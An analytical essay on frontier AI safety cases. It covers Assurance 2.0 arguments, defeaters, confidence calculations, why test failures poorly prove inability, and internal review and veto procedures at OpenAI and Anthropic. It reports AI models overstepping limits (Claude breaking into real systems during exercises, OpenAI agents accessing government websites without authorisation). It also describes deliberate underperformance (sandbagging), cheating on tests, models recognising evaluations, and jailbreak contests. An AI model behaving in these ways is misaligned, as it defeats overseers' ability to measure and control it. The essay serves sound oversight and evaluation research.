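Each block can have a side-claim of the kind used in the cyber template. In the decomposition above, the side-claim is that no time passes between the activities. Bloomfield and Rushby require every step to be deductive, so that the side-claim and subclaims together guarantee the parent claim. If the subclaims merely make the parent claim likely, they argue, then either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Rushby had earlier described the arguments in real cases as inductive. Assurance 2.0 keeps the uncertainty of such arguments but moves it from the reasoning steps into the premises, where a reviewer can find it.

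Any argument becomes valid if its author adds the side-claim "if these subclaims are true, the parent claim is true", so requiring validity is useful only if the author must then defend that side-claim. For a decomposition over hazards, the side-claim is that the list contains every hazard and that the case considers them both singly and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept, as support, evidence that the developer diligently applied a well-established method of hazard analysis. This is harder for AI systems, and their research agenda includes developing new methods of hazard analysis for such systems.

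The restriction to a few blocks makes validity easy to check. A software tool, Clarissa/ASCE, confirms that the diagram is connected, that it has a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. It doesn't interpret the words in the boxes, so a well-connected diagram would pass even if its claims had nothing to do with the AI system. Soundness also requires the premises to be true, and people have to judge that.

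Evidence enters the argument in two stages. An evidence incorporation block supports a claim about something measured, and a substitution block above it uses that claim to support one about something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. That measured claim was correct, but people first drew the wrong useful claim from it, that the fuselage needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the measurements left out planes with badly hit engines because those planes had not come back, and he advised armouring the engines instead.

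The assessor also has to decide how much the evidence adds to what people already believed. High confidence in a claim after a test may be left over from before it. One of several measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how probable it is if C is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)]

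Suppose C is that a model cannot carry out a certain attack, and E is a low score on a test of it. A model without the ability would score low with, say, 95 per cent probability. If the testers are careless, a model that has the ability might still score low 60 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 1.6, so the low score is very weak evidence for C. If careful testing cuts the 60 per cent to 5, the ratio is 19, and the same score is much stronger evidence.

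### Defeaters and the doubts that remain

Anyone who writes an Assurance 2.0 case also has to argue against it. The original manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), made defeaters and the answers to them part of the case, so that assessors could use them when judging how much confidence to place in it. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who valued proofs more for the doubts they raise than for their power to convince.

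Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters into three types. Consider the claim, based on drill timings, that staff can take the model offline within a day. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim directly, such as a log of a real shutdown that took three days. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, such as an admission that someone wrote down the timings from memory. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, if staff knew about the drill in advance, the timings could be accurate and still be a poor guide to a real emergency.

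As soon as a reviewer attaches a defeater, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. The author then has three options:

- Refute the defeater with an argument of its own, which may include a defeater of the defeater.
- Concede the point and change the argument, or the system.
- Accept the defeater as a residual doubt, if its consequences are small enough.

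Authors can keep refuted defeaters in the file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. They can also argue the whole case in reverse, starting from "the system is unsafe" and trying to refute it. By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby counted the step that negates a claim as a sixth block (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*).

A false subclaim leaves its parent claim unsupported but not necessarily false. If removal turns out to take two days, the third subclaim in the fragment is false, but the developer may still meet the seven-day limit by revising the safety case in four days instead of five. The author still has to repair the argument before anyone can rely on it.

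Because developers are prone to confirmation bias, Barrett and colleagues want some people to have the task of finding faults in the case. The search starts within the team that writes the case, continues with colleagues who had no part in it, and ends with outsiders. In one technique, the pre-mortem, the team imagines that the case has failed and looks for the most likely reason. Outsiders can find serious faults, such as the risk of inadvertent launch that an external review found in a missile defence system. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution offset each other. But a trial also has an independent judge, which the process lacks if the developer employs both sides and decides the verdict.

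The search stops when the case is indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. It means that people have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, as long as they would not change it either. This standard is very demanding for a frontier model, because a better way of prompting the model or a new tool for it to use could reveal an ability that the developer had argued was absent.

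Residual doubts must themselves be assessed. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, a doubt that poses a significant risk cannot remain residual. Minor doubts can remain if there are few enough. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program may be acceptable where a hundred would not be. Any number of negligible doubts can remain.

Barrett and colleagues found that this stage fails for novel attacks. If the developer doubts that its monitoring would notice such an attack in time, then to accept that doubt it has to estimate the likelihood and harm of an attack nobody has yet imagined. They suggest arguing instead that society could withstand and recover from the damage. That might work for some attacks, but it requires evidence about hospitals, banks and power companies, which an AI developer doesn't control.

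### Putting a number on confidence

Even when a case is sound, a decision-maker still has to judge how far to trust it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a claim from confidence in that claim. A weather forecaster who claims that tomorrow will be sunny can be 95 per cent confident if such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. "The model poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence, while "the chance of damage above a billion dollars is at most 1 per cent" is weaker and may deserve more. When a decision needs an explicit probability of failure, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put it in the claim, so that the argument has to justify it.

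Confidence in a whole argument depends on confidence in its parts. Suppose a claim needs five subclaims, and the assessors are 95 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Even without assuming independence, the assessors can add up the doubts. If each of the five subclaims has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25 per cent, so the probability that all five are true is at least 75 per cent. This minimum is called a Fréchet bound. The probability is 75 per cent if no two subclaims can be false together, and 95 per cent if all five can only be false together. Assuming independence gives about 77 per cent, which is close to the worst case.

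Combining figures without such a check can give a wrong result. Zhao suggests that when two models vote, a conservative robustness score for the pair is the lower of their separate scores, which are 0.8 and 0.6 in the example. But if the pair fails whenever either model does, its score could be as low as 0.4.

The 77 per cent figure leaves out a lot, most importantly any doubt about the argument step. It is the probability that all five subclaims are true, but the parent claim follows only if those five are enough. If the assessors are 90 per cent confident that they are, the figure falls to about 70 per cent, assuming this doubt is independent of the others, and the floor falls to 65 per cent. If nobody writes down a side-claim for the step, the calculation treats it as certain. The 95 per cent figures are also opinions, and one optimistic assessor can inflate all five without the multiplication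 revealing it.

An author can also raise the result of this calculation from 77 to 81 per cent by deleting one of the five subclaims, even though the case then contains less. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, but reply that deleting a necessary subclaim breaks the deductive step above it, so the author has to repair the argument and reassess it. That protects a case whose reviewers check the logic first, but it doesn't help an executive who sees only the final percentage.

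### The counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which represent how the probability of one statement depends on others. Another five used Dempster–Shafer theory or similar approaches, which can distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence for it. Graydon and Holloway changed the worked examples that the methods' inventors had published and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, showed that every method could give implausible results. They also found, as Barrett and colleagues report, that the inventors had usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against historical records. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

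Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they tried to do two jobs at once, judging whether an argument was sound and measuring confidence in it. Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after people have judged the case sound. But its own sums were crude. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending multiplication and the adding of doubts for general use, and in December they published a replacement that chooses a formula according to how the subclaims are related. Applied to five subclaims at 95 per cent, the old and new formulas give very different answers:

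| How the five subclaims are related | Formula | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and may be dependent | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | At least 75% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 77% |
| Each covers one of five equally weighted situations | Average the confidences | 95% |
| All remove the same doubts | Take the highest confidence | 95% |
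| Each supports the parent claim separately and independently | Multiply the doubts, and subtract from 1 | Over 99.9999% |

The last row is for separate lines of evidence, like the four that Anthropic offers for its claim that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. In that row, 95 per cent is the confidence that each line would give in the parent claim by itself. The choice of row matters far more than whether an assessor writes 94 or 96, and the assessor has to make it by judging the argument, because the five figures don't determine it.

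Bloomfield and Rushby report that the new method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. It still produces odd results. In one of their examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, they give 99.5 per cent together. The assessors are 90 per cent confident in the side-claim that the two are diverse and independent enough, so the formula multiplies 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and gives 89.5. Adding the analysis has therefore reduced confidence below the 95 per cent from testing alone. The multiplication treats all the evidence as worthless if testing and analysis overlap, but by the formula in the table's fourth row, even total overlap would leave 95 per cent. Allowing for both independence and total overlap gives about 99 per cent.

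The averaging formula also doesn't suit every argument. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to an argument about two hazards and their combination, with confidences of 90, 95 and 80 per cent and weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The average is 90.5 per cent, although confidence in one part is only 80 per cent. This makes sense if only one of the three situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. Averaging would be wrong for a claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, because a released model has to be acceptable on all three at once.

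Many practitioners distrust such calculations. Of 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had a negative view of numerical methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. An alternative is to count defeaters. A score of 8|10 means that the author has resolved eight of the ten defeaters in the argument. But the count doesn't show how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the two unresolved ones may be the ones that matter. It also doesn't show how thoroughly a team looked for defeaters, since a team that identifies only one and resolves it scores 1|1.

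### A frontier AI case in numbers

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to their fragment before the new formulas existed. They assigned illustrative figures of 60, 90 and 80 per cent to the evidence for detection, revision and removal, and further figures to the side-claims. Multiplying the figures gave 20 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding the doubts gave a total above 100 per cent, so the lower bound on confidence was zero. The argument therefore guarantees no confidence in the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

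The 20 per cent is not an estimate of anything, because the inputs were invented. Barrett and colleagues get a more useful result by working backwards from a target confidence. The fragment has seven components that need a confidence figure: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that no time passes between the activities. If all seven have the same figure, each needs about 99.3 per cent to give 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. Both methods give nearly the same answer, because they converge when doubts are small. A complete safety case has many more components, and 95 per cent may be too low for a catastrophic risk.

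A more suitable formula would not necessarily give a higher figure. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and concluded that multiplication was the right choice for these three subclaims, because each activity depends on the success of the one before. They obtained about 22 per cent for the three together. Several independent lines of evidence for the same claim could give a much higher figure, but a developer can't turn a sequence of necessary steps into independent evidence by choosing another formula.

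Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the input figures depend less on individual opinion. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, by using language models as the experts. They value the method because other people can repeat it and inspect the reasoning. Repeatability helps when an outsider doubts a developer's figure, but a panel of similar models may make the same mistake every time.

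Overall, they found numerical confidence hard to obtain but still recommended trying, because the attempt shows authors where a case is weak. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use the figures to compare arguments, or parts of one argument, and to give little weight to their absolute values. Bloomfield and Rushby had already argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement could capture confidence in a case.

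For an inability argument, many of the input figures would have to come from tests of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, give very low confidence when nobody understands in detail how the system works. They think we lack a theory for drawing useful conclusions, such as the absence of an ability, from measurements, such as a low score. Without one, a developer has no principled way to decide whether a low score justifies 60 per cent confidence or 99.3 per cent.

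## Can test results show what a model cannot do?

A single success is enough to prove an ability. In January 2026, during a hacking exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real company's system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the exercise to the internet. The incident shows, without any statistics, that the model could break into at least one real system. A failure would have shown only that the model did not get into that system, with those tools, on that occasion.

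*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The framework also separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Tests record performance, but an argument that a model cannot do something needs a conclusion about competence. Because the definition requires reliable success, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would not count as capable. That success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

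### What fifty failures show

Suppose a model attempts a hacking task 50 times and fails every time. Its true success rate may be zero, but a small positive rate could also produce 50 failures. If the rate per attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 50 fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

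(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model with a success rate above 5.8 per cent would succeed at least once in more than 95 per cent of test runs of 50 attempts, so a run with no successes is good evidence against rates that high but does little to exclude lower ones. At a rate of 5.8 per cent, a user who tries 100 times has a 99.75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because 100 attempts are two runs of 50 and the chance that both fail completely is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent.

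Even if every test attempt fails, the true success rate could still be high enough to give a user who makes the same number of attempts a 95 per cent chance of success. This holds however many attempts the testers make, so they have to make far more than the attacker they are worried about would.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
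| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

These are the worst rates that fit the results, and the true rate may be far lower. Repeated attempts also help only a user who can recognise success. A hacker knows at once whether a stolen password works, but someone following faulty laboratory instructions could lose months on each attempt.

Low rates do occur in practice. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models to try to get past their safeguards. The contest measured safeguards rather than ability, but the arithmetic is the same. About 2.8 per cent of all messages succeeded, compared with 0.3 per cent of those sent to the most resistant model. At 0.3 per cent, a tester would have an 86 per cent chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts, and a 95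 per cent chance of at least one in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the test tasks represent the real ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. The first assumption is easy to violate. If the 50 attempts consisted of ten at each of five exercises, and the model always fails or always succeeds on a given exercise, the testers have made only five observations, and the upper bound rises to 45 per cent.

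The contest's participants must also have varied greatly in skill or persistence. They sent over 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 of them ever succeeded. If everyone had sent the average number of messages, each with the same independent chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what the most capable attacker could do.

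### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied how using the same prompts for every model affects measurements of its ability to tell a test from real use. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues searched a pool of 20 questions for the best set of up to five for each model. They scored each model by how often it rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on this scale, but for GPT-5.4 they worked about as well as the tailored ones. The researchers concluded that nobody can know in advance which models a fixed set will suit.

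Developers sometimes admit that a test may not have brought out a model's full ability. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could judge how often to take a harmful action for the best strategic effect. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found the model under-elicited, enough to weaken Anthropic's confidence in the result, and had no alternative test. thezvi would assume that future models have the ability, and would distrust a low score because the model has an incentive to fail.

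A developer can reply by testing with better prompts and tools, or by leaving a margin between the model's score and the threshold. A margin is the more useful reply to an outsider because it allows for methods the testers did not think of. To avoid guessing the margin's size, the developer should base it on measurements like those of Li and colleagues, who compared careful and routine elicitation on the same task.

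### Proxy tasks and real harm

In each of the four Claude incidents that Anthropic investigated, the model got into a real system during a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. The incidents accidentally tested whether such exercises resemble real hacking, and they show that skill in the exercises can carry over to real targets. They don't show that a model which fails the exercises would also fail against real targets, and an argument that a model can't hack needs evidence of this.

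Li and colleagues collected transcripts that give a rough measure of how much many tests differ from real use. On a subset of the benchmarks, three frontier models identified test transcripts as tests more than 83 per cent of the time on average. The models must have detected some difference from real use, although it may have been harmless, such as tidier phrasing.

Nobody can check a proxy test for weapons capability against building a real weapon, and whether an inability claim holds depends heavily on what the developer has to show. The Next Web reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from whether a model can "significantly help" to whether it can "functionally substitute". A model that did half of an expert's work would be significant help, but it would not replace the expert. The same test result could therefore refute an inability claim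 under the old wording but not under the new one.

Developers can compensate for an imperfect proxy test by making it easier than causing the harm. If a model can't solve a simplified version of the task with the obstacles removed, it probably can't manage the full task. This approach works well while the model keeps failing, but a model will pass an easier test sooner.

### Worn-out benchmarks

Passing an easy proxy task removes one reason to think a model can't do the harmful task, but it doesn't show that the model can. Testers call a benchmark saturated when models score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them.

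By February 2026 this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and so could not automate research. The capability claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

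In a review from May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. This later evidence is reasonable support for a claim about the model in May, but it could not have supported the decision to release the model because it was not yet available.

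The problem remained in August, when Anthropic acknowledged in its Risk Report that its task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the models covered by the report had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

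Developers can write harder tests, though how long these stay useful depends on how fast capabilities grow. They can also stop claiming that a model lacks an ability. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed down its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. When a claim is about safety, a lack of good evidence should count against the model, as it did here.

### Models that recognise a test

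Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest.

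Every model that judged transcripts in the study was biased towards rating conversations with Claude models as more like real use, whatever the user had asked for. In a separate experiment with six models, the identity of the model that had produced a real-use transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Mixing transcripts from different models can change which model appears most aware, so the exact ranking is less reliable than the finding that all 12 models did much better than chance.

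Asking a model directly whether it is being tested should reveal more recognition than occurs spontaneously, provided the model answers honestly, but nobody has yet tested whether it does. Reading what a model writes while it works can miss recognition. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which models without written reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1 per cent of the time, though they did not obviously behave as if unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for internal signs of recognition by training simple classifiers on the activations of six models. For every model, the best classifier separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7.

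Recognising a test matters only if it changes the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht et al., who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. This is the best current evidence against the worry that recognition distorts results, but it covers only recognition that the models put into words. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. In capability tests, a model that recognises the test might hold back, which lowers its score, or exploit the artificial set-up to cheat, which raises it. An inflated score is the less dangerous error when the developer is trying to show that the model cannot do something.

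Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. One method is to remove the end of a real conversation and have the model under test rewrite it. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the model from the original conversation still affected the scores, even with nine messages removed. Developers can also alter the model's internal activations. Hua et al. trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then showed that altering its activations made it behave during the test as it would with real users. Outside testers usually can't do this because they have no access to the model's internals.

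### Deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers to find out whether testers can detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other team tried to identify those models by questioning them, examining their internals or training them further, but could not do so reliably.

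The researchers had more success recovering the hidden ability. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. This training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging. That matters less for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do the task, and if an honest model's score rises after one demonstration, its earlier score also understated its ability.

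The method only partly answers doubters. It requires a correct demonstration, which testers may not have for a dangerous task that no one has carried out. Models that people trained to underperform may also be easier to restore to full performance than a model that began underperforming on its own.

Psychologists who check whether patients are exaggerating an impairment look for scores below what guessing would produce. Someone who guesses on 100 two-option questions will get 35 or fewer right less than 0.2 per cent of the time, so a score of 30 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models instructed to underperform. It did not detect the underperformance, because the models tended to favour answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. A score near chance therefore doesn't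 rule out sandbagging.

Reading a model's reasoning is another way to check its test results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that it could detect misconduct. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR further confidence that the test results were not misleading. Such answers can add facts that an outsider could not get from the model's scores, but the outsider has to trust the company.

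### The limitations that Anthropic admits

Anthropic lists four limitations of the misalignment argument in its August 2026 Risk Report. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they might change suddenly with scale. Evaluation awareness may also be more common than the company believes, and some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

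The doubts about covert capabilities and evaluation awareness are connected. If the models recognise more tests than Anthropic thinks, both their low scores on covert tasks and their good behaviour in the alignment assessment deserve less trust. A reader who treated the limitations as separate small doubts would miss that a single mistake would weaken both parts of the case.

The possibility of a sudden change with scale matters most for Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than anything the company has released. Context-dependent misalignment concerns what a model is inclined to do, but tests can miss it too if it is rare. A behaviour that appears in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 tests.

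thezvi complains that the report concedes objections without changing its conclusions. This is a little harsh, since Anthropic did raise its misalignment rating. Nor are the difficulties peculiar to Anthropic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

### Why testing alone is not enough

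Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing by itself insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks, and would expect it to fall short even if every test were realistic and every model did its best. Critical computer systems are typically allowed less than one dangerous failure per billion demands. By the same calculation as for the 50 failed attempts, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion tests without a dangerous failure. At one test a second, that would take 95 years, and a changed system might need a new set of tests.

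Bloomfield and Rushby also rule out the detailed understanding that engineers normally rely on instead, so they advise trusting a machine-learning system as little as possible. They would surround it with guards, simpler components that monitor the system and step in when it goes wrong. Some guards would be conventionally engineered so that they could be assured by ordinary methods. The assurance case would then need only weak assumptions about the model.

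Guards need assurance too. In the Claude incidents, isolation from the internet was supposed to act as a guard, and a configuration error removed it. A guard also has to detect danger. A pressure valve can do this mechanically, but a filter for requests about weapons usually needs machine learning itself. Bloomfield and Rushby face the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard has to detect what is on the road. They suggest several layers of different guards, with conventional components behind them. They would also rely on learning from failures when society can recover from the harm. They rule this out for irreversible catastrophes, where they recommend looking for near misses.

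Their standard of one in a billion suits random faults better than abilities. A model that lacks a necessary skill will not acquire it by luck on the billionth attempt. For an inability argument, knowing why the model fails can therefore be more useful than seeing another thousand failures. On a ten-stage task, a model that never gets past the second stage in 50 attempts and one that often reaches the ninth but never finishes both score zero, but only the first result gives much reassurance that the model cannot do the task.

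Testers can also check that their test can detect the ability by running it on a model or person known to have it. If that model or person fails too, the set-up is at fault, and the earlier failures don't show that the tested model lacks the ability.

Anthropic made a check of this kind when it searched its records for incidents like the four break-ins. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is good evidence that the search works, but four is a small number. A search that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would still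 find all four about one time in 20.

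## Who reads the case inside the company, and what can they do?

Tests leave doubts about what a model can do, and somebody in the company has to decide whether to go ahead anyway. The team that trained the model needs to know which of its choices the argument depends on. If the case assumes that a training environment has no internet connection, an engineer who adds one has broken the argument, perhaps without knowing it. Safety staff need the evidence, including raw transcripts and failed tests, to judge whether each step of the argument holds. Executives need the top claim, the remaining doubts, and the conditions that would change the answer. Board members get most of their information from the executives, so they most need someone else to write them an account of any disagreement.

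*Safety cases for frontier AI* recommended the method for companies regulating themselves as well as for governments. In self-regulation, the same company writes the case, reviews it and bears the consequences if it is rejected, so it matters a lot who inside the company can reject it.

### A case before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star we are building towards". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases "as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power", because complex new behaviour emerges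 at each level of capability.

This wording allows a team to continue training with a document that falls short of a safety case. OpenAI called its guidelines initial and was still writing the framework that would codify them. But the guidelines partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that frontier developers argue for safety mainly at release.

OpenAI had been moving in this direction since the summer. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named two events that had made the work more urgent: a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered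 more evidence from smaller ones.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, and the guidelines appeared the following week. In August, the company had warned that a model could do damage while still being developed and tested. A case written for the model's release would have come too late to address that danger.

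### The dissenting report

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes OpenAI's review procedure. Once the safety case is complete, someone else looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the training run.

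The independent assessment is the most useful part of the dissenting report, because an executive can't tell from a list of defeaters how much they matter. A dissenter might consider the run safe despite finding twelve defeaters, or unsafe because of just one.

The dissenter's place in the company matters too. 卜's Chinese phrase can mean either a member of another team or another member of the same team. A teammate would understand the details better, but would also share the authors' deadline and probably many of their assumptions. A member of another team has less to lose from a delay. Appointing a critic may or may not make the final decision less biased, but the procedure at least puts an objection in writing and obliges someone to answer it.

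### What a veto is worth

Suppose that a case has a fatal flaw and that each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing it, independently of the others. If any one reviewer can stop the run, the chance that somebody does so is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

If stopping the run took a majority, the chance would be only 0.5. But letting any one reviewer stop it also blocks more good runs. If each reviewer would wrongly reject one sound case in ten, this stricter rule would block 27 per cent of sound cases, compared with about 3 per cent under majority rule. Blocking that many is reasonable when a mistake could do irreversible harm, but harder to justify when a mistake would probably only waste a few days of computing.

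The calculation overstates how well the veto system works, because all three reviewers read the same case and the same dissenting report. If the case omits something and the dissenter doesn't notice, all three reviewers will tend to miss it, and three vetoes may protect the company little better than one.

The three also have different incentives. The head of research is responsible for the run that the veto would stop, and the chief scientist's job is also mainly about research. Only the head of safety has safety as a main duty. OpenAI tries to change the other two's incentives through their performance reviews. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that senior leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that their appraisals take both into account. This gives a research leader a reason to want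 a good case, but it could also be a reason to want few recorded incidents, so the appraisal should reward reporting problems as well as avoiding them.

The dissenter has no veto in 卜's account. The guidelines also give internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, access to the case, and give auditors enough access to check that its contents are true. This access matters because reviewers who see only the finished argument can check its logic but not its premises. According to IT之家, OpenAI had already begun implementing the recommendations and expected to adjust them further.

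### Who decides on a release

The September guidelines concern training, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a separate process for release. OpenAI documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. This resembles a small safety case with its defeaters listed. The justification draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and on outside experts where available.

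The framework also affects who has to prove what. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that rule, an internal reviewer only has to show that the argument for a model's inability fails, not that the model is dangerous.

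Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The board can intervene. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, with the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. By then, the committee had reviewed the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether its o1 model was fit for launch, as well as the results of the safety tests.

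OpenAI later restructured under agreements that also cover the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors whether OpenAI keeps to its mission, says the nonprofit oversees the company's safety decisions through the committee, which can require the company to mitigate risks. The company must consider only its mission in making these decisions. The committee's formal powers are strong, but board members can use them only if they learn of a problem in time. Direct access to the cases and the dissenting reports would help because the committee would not have to rely on a summary by the executives whose decision it might overturn.

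Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. Internal teams with relevant knowledge gave feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, then made the final decision. In general, Anthropic committed to sharing the decision, the report and the feedback with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, before deploying the model. Sending the feedback with the report lets the board read some of the dissent in its original form. Staff could also report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously.

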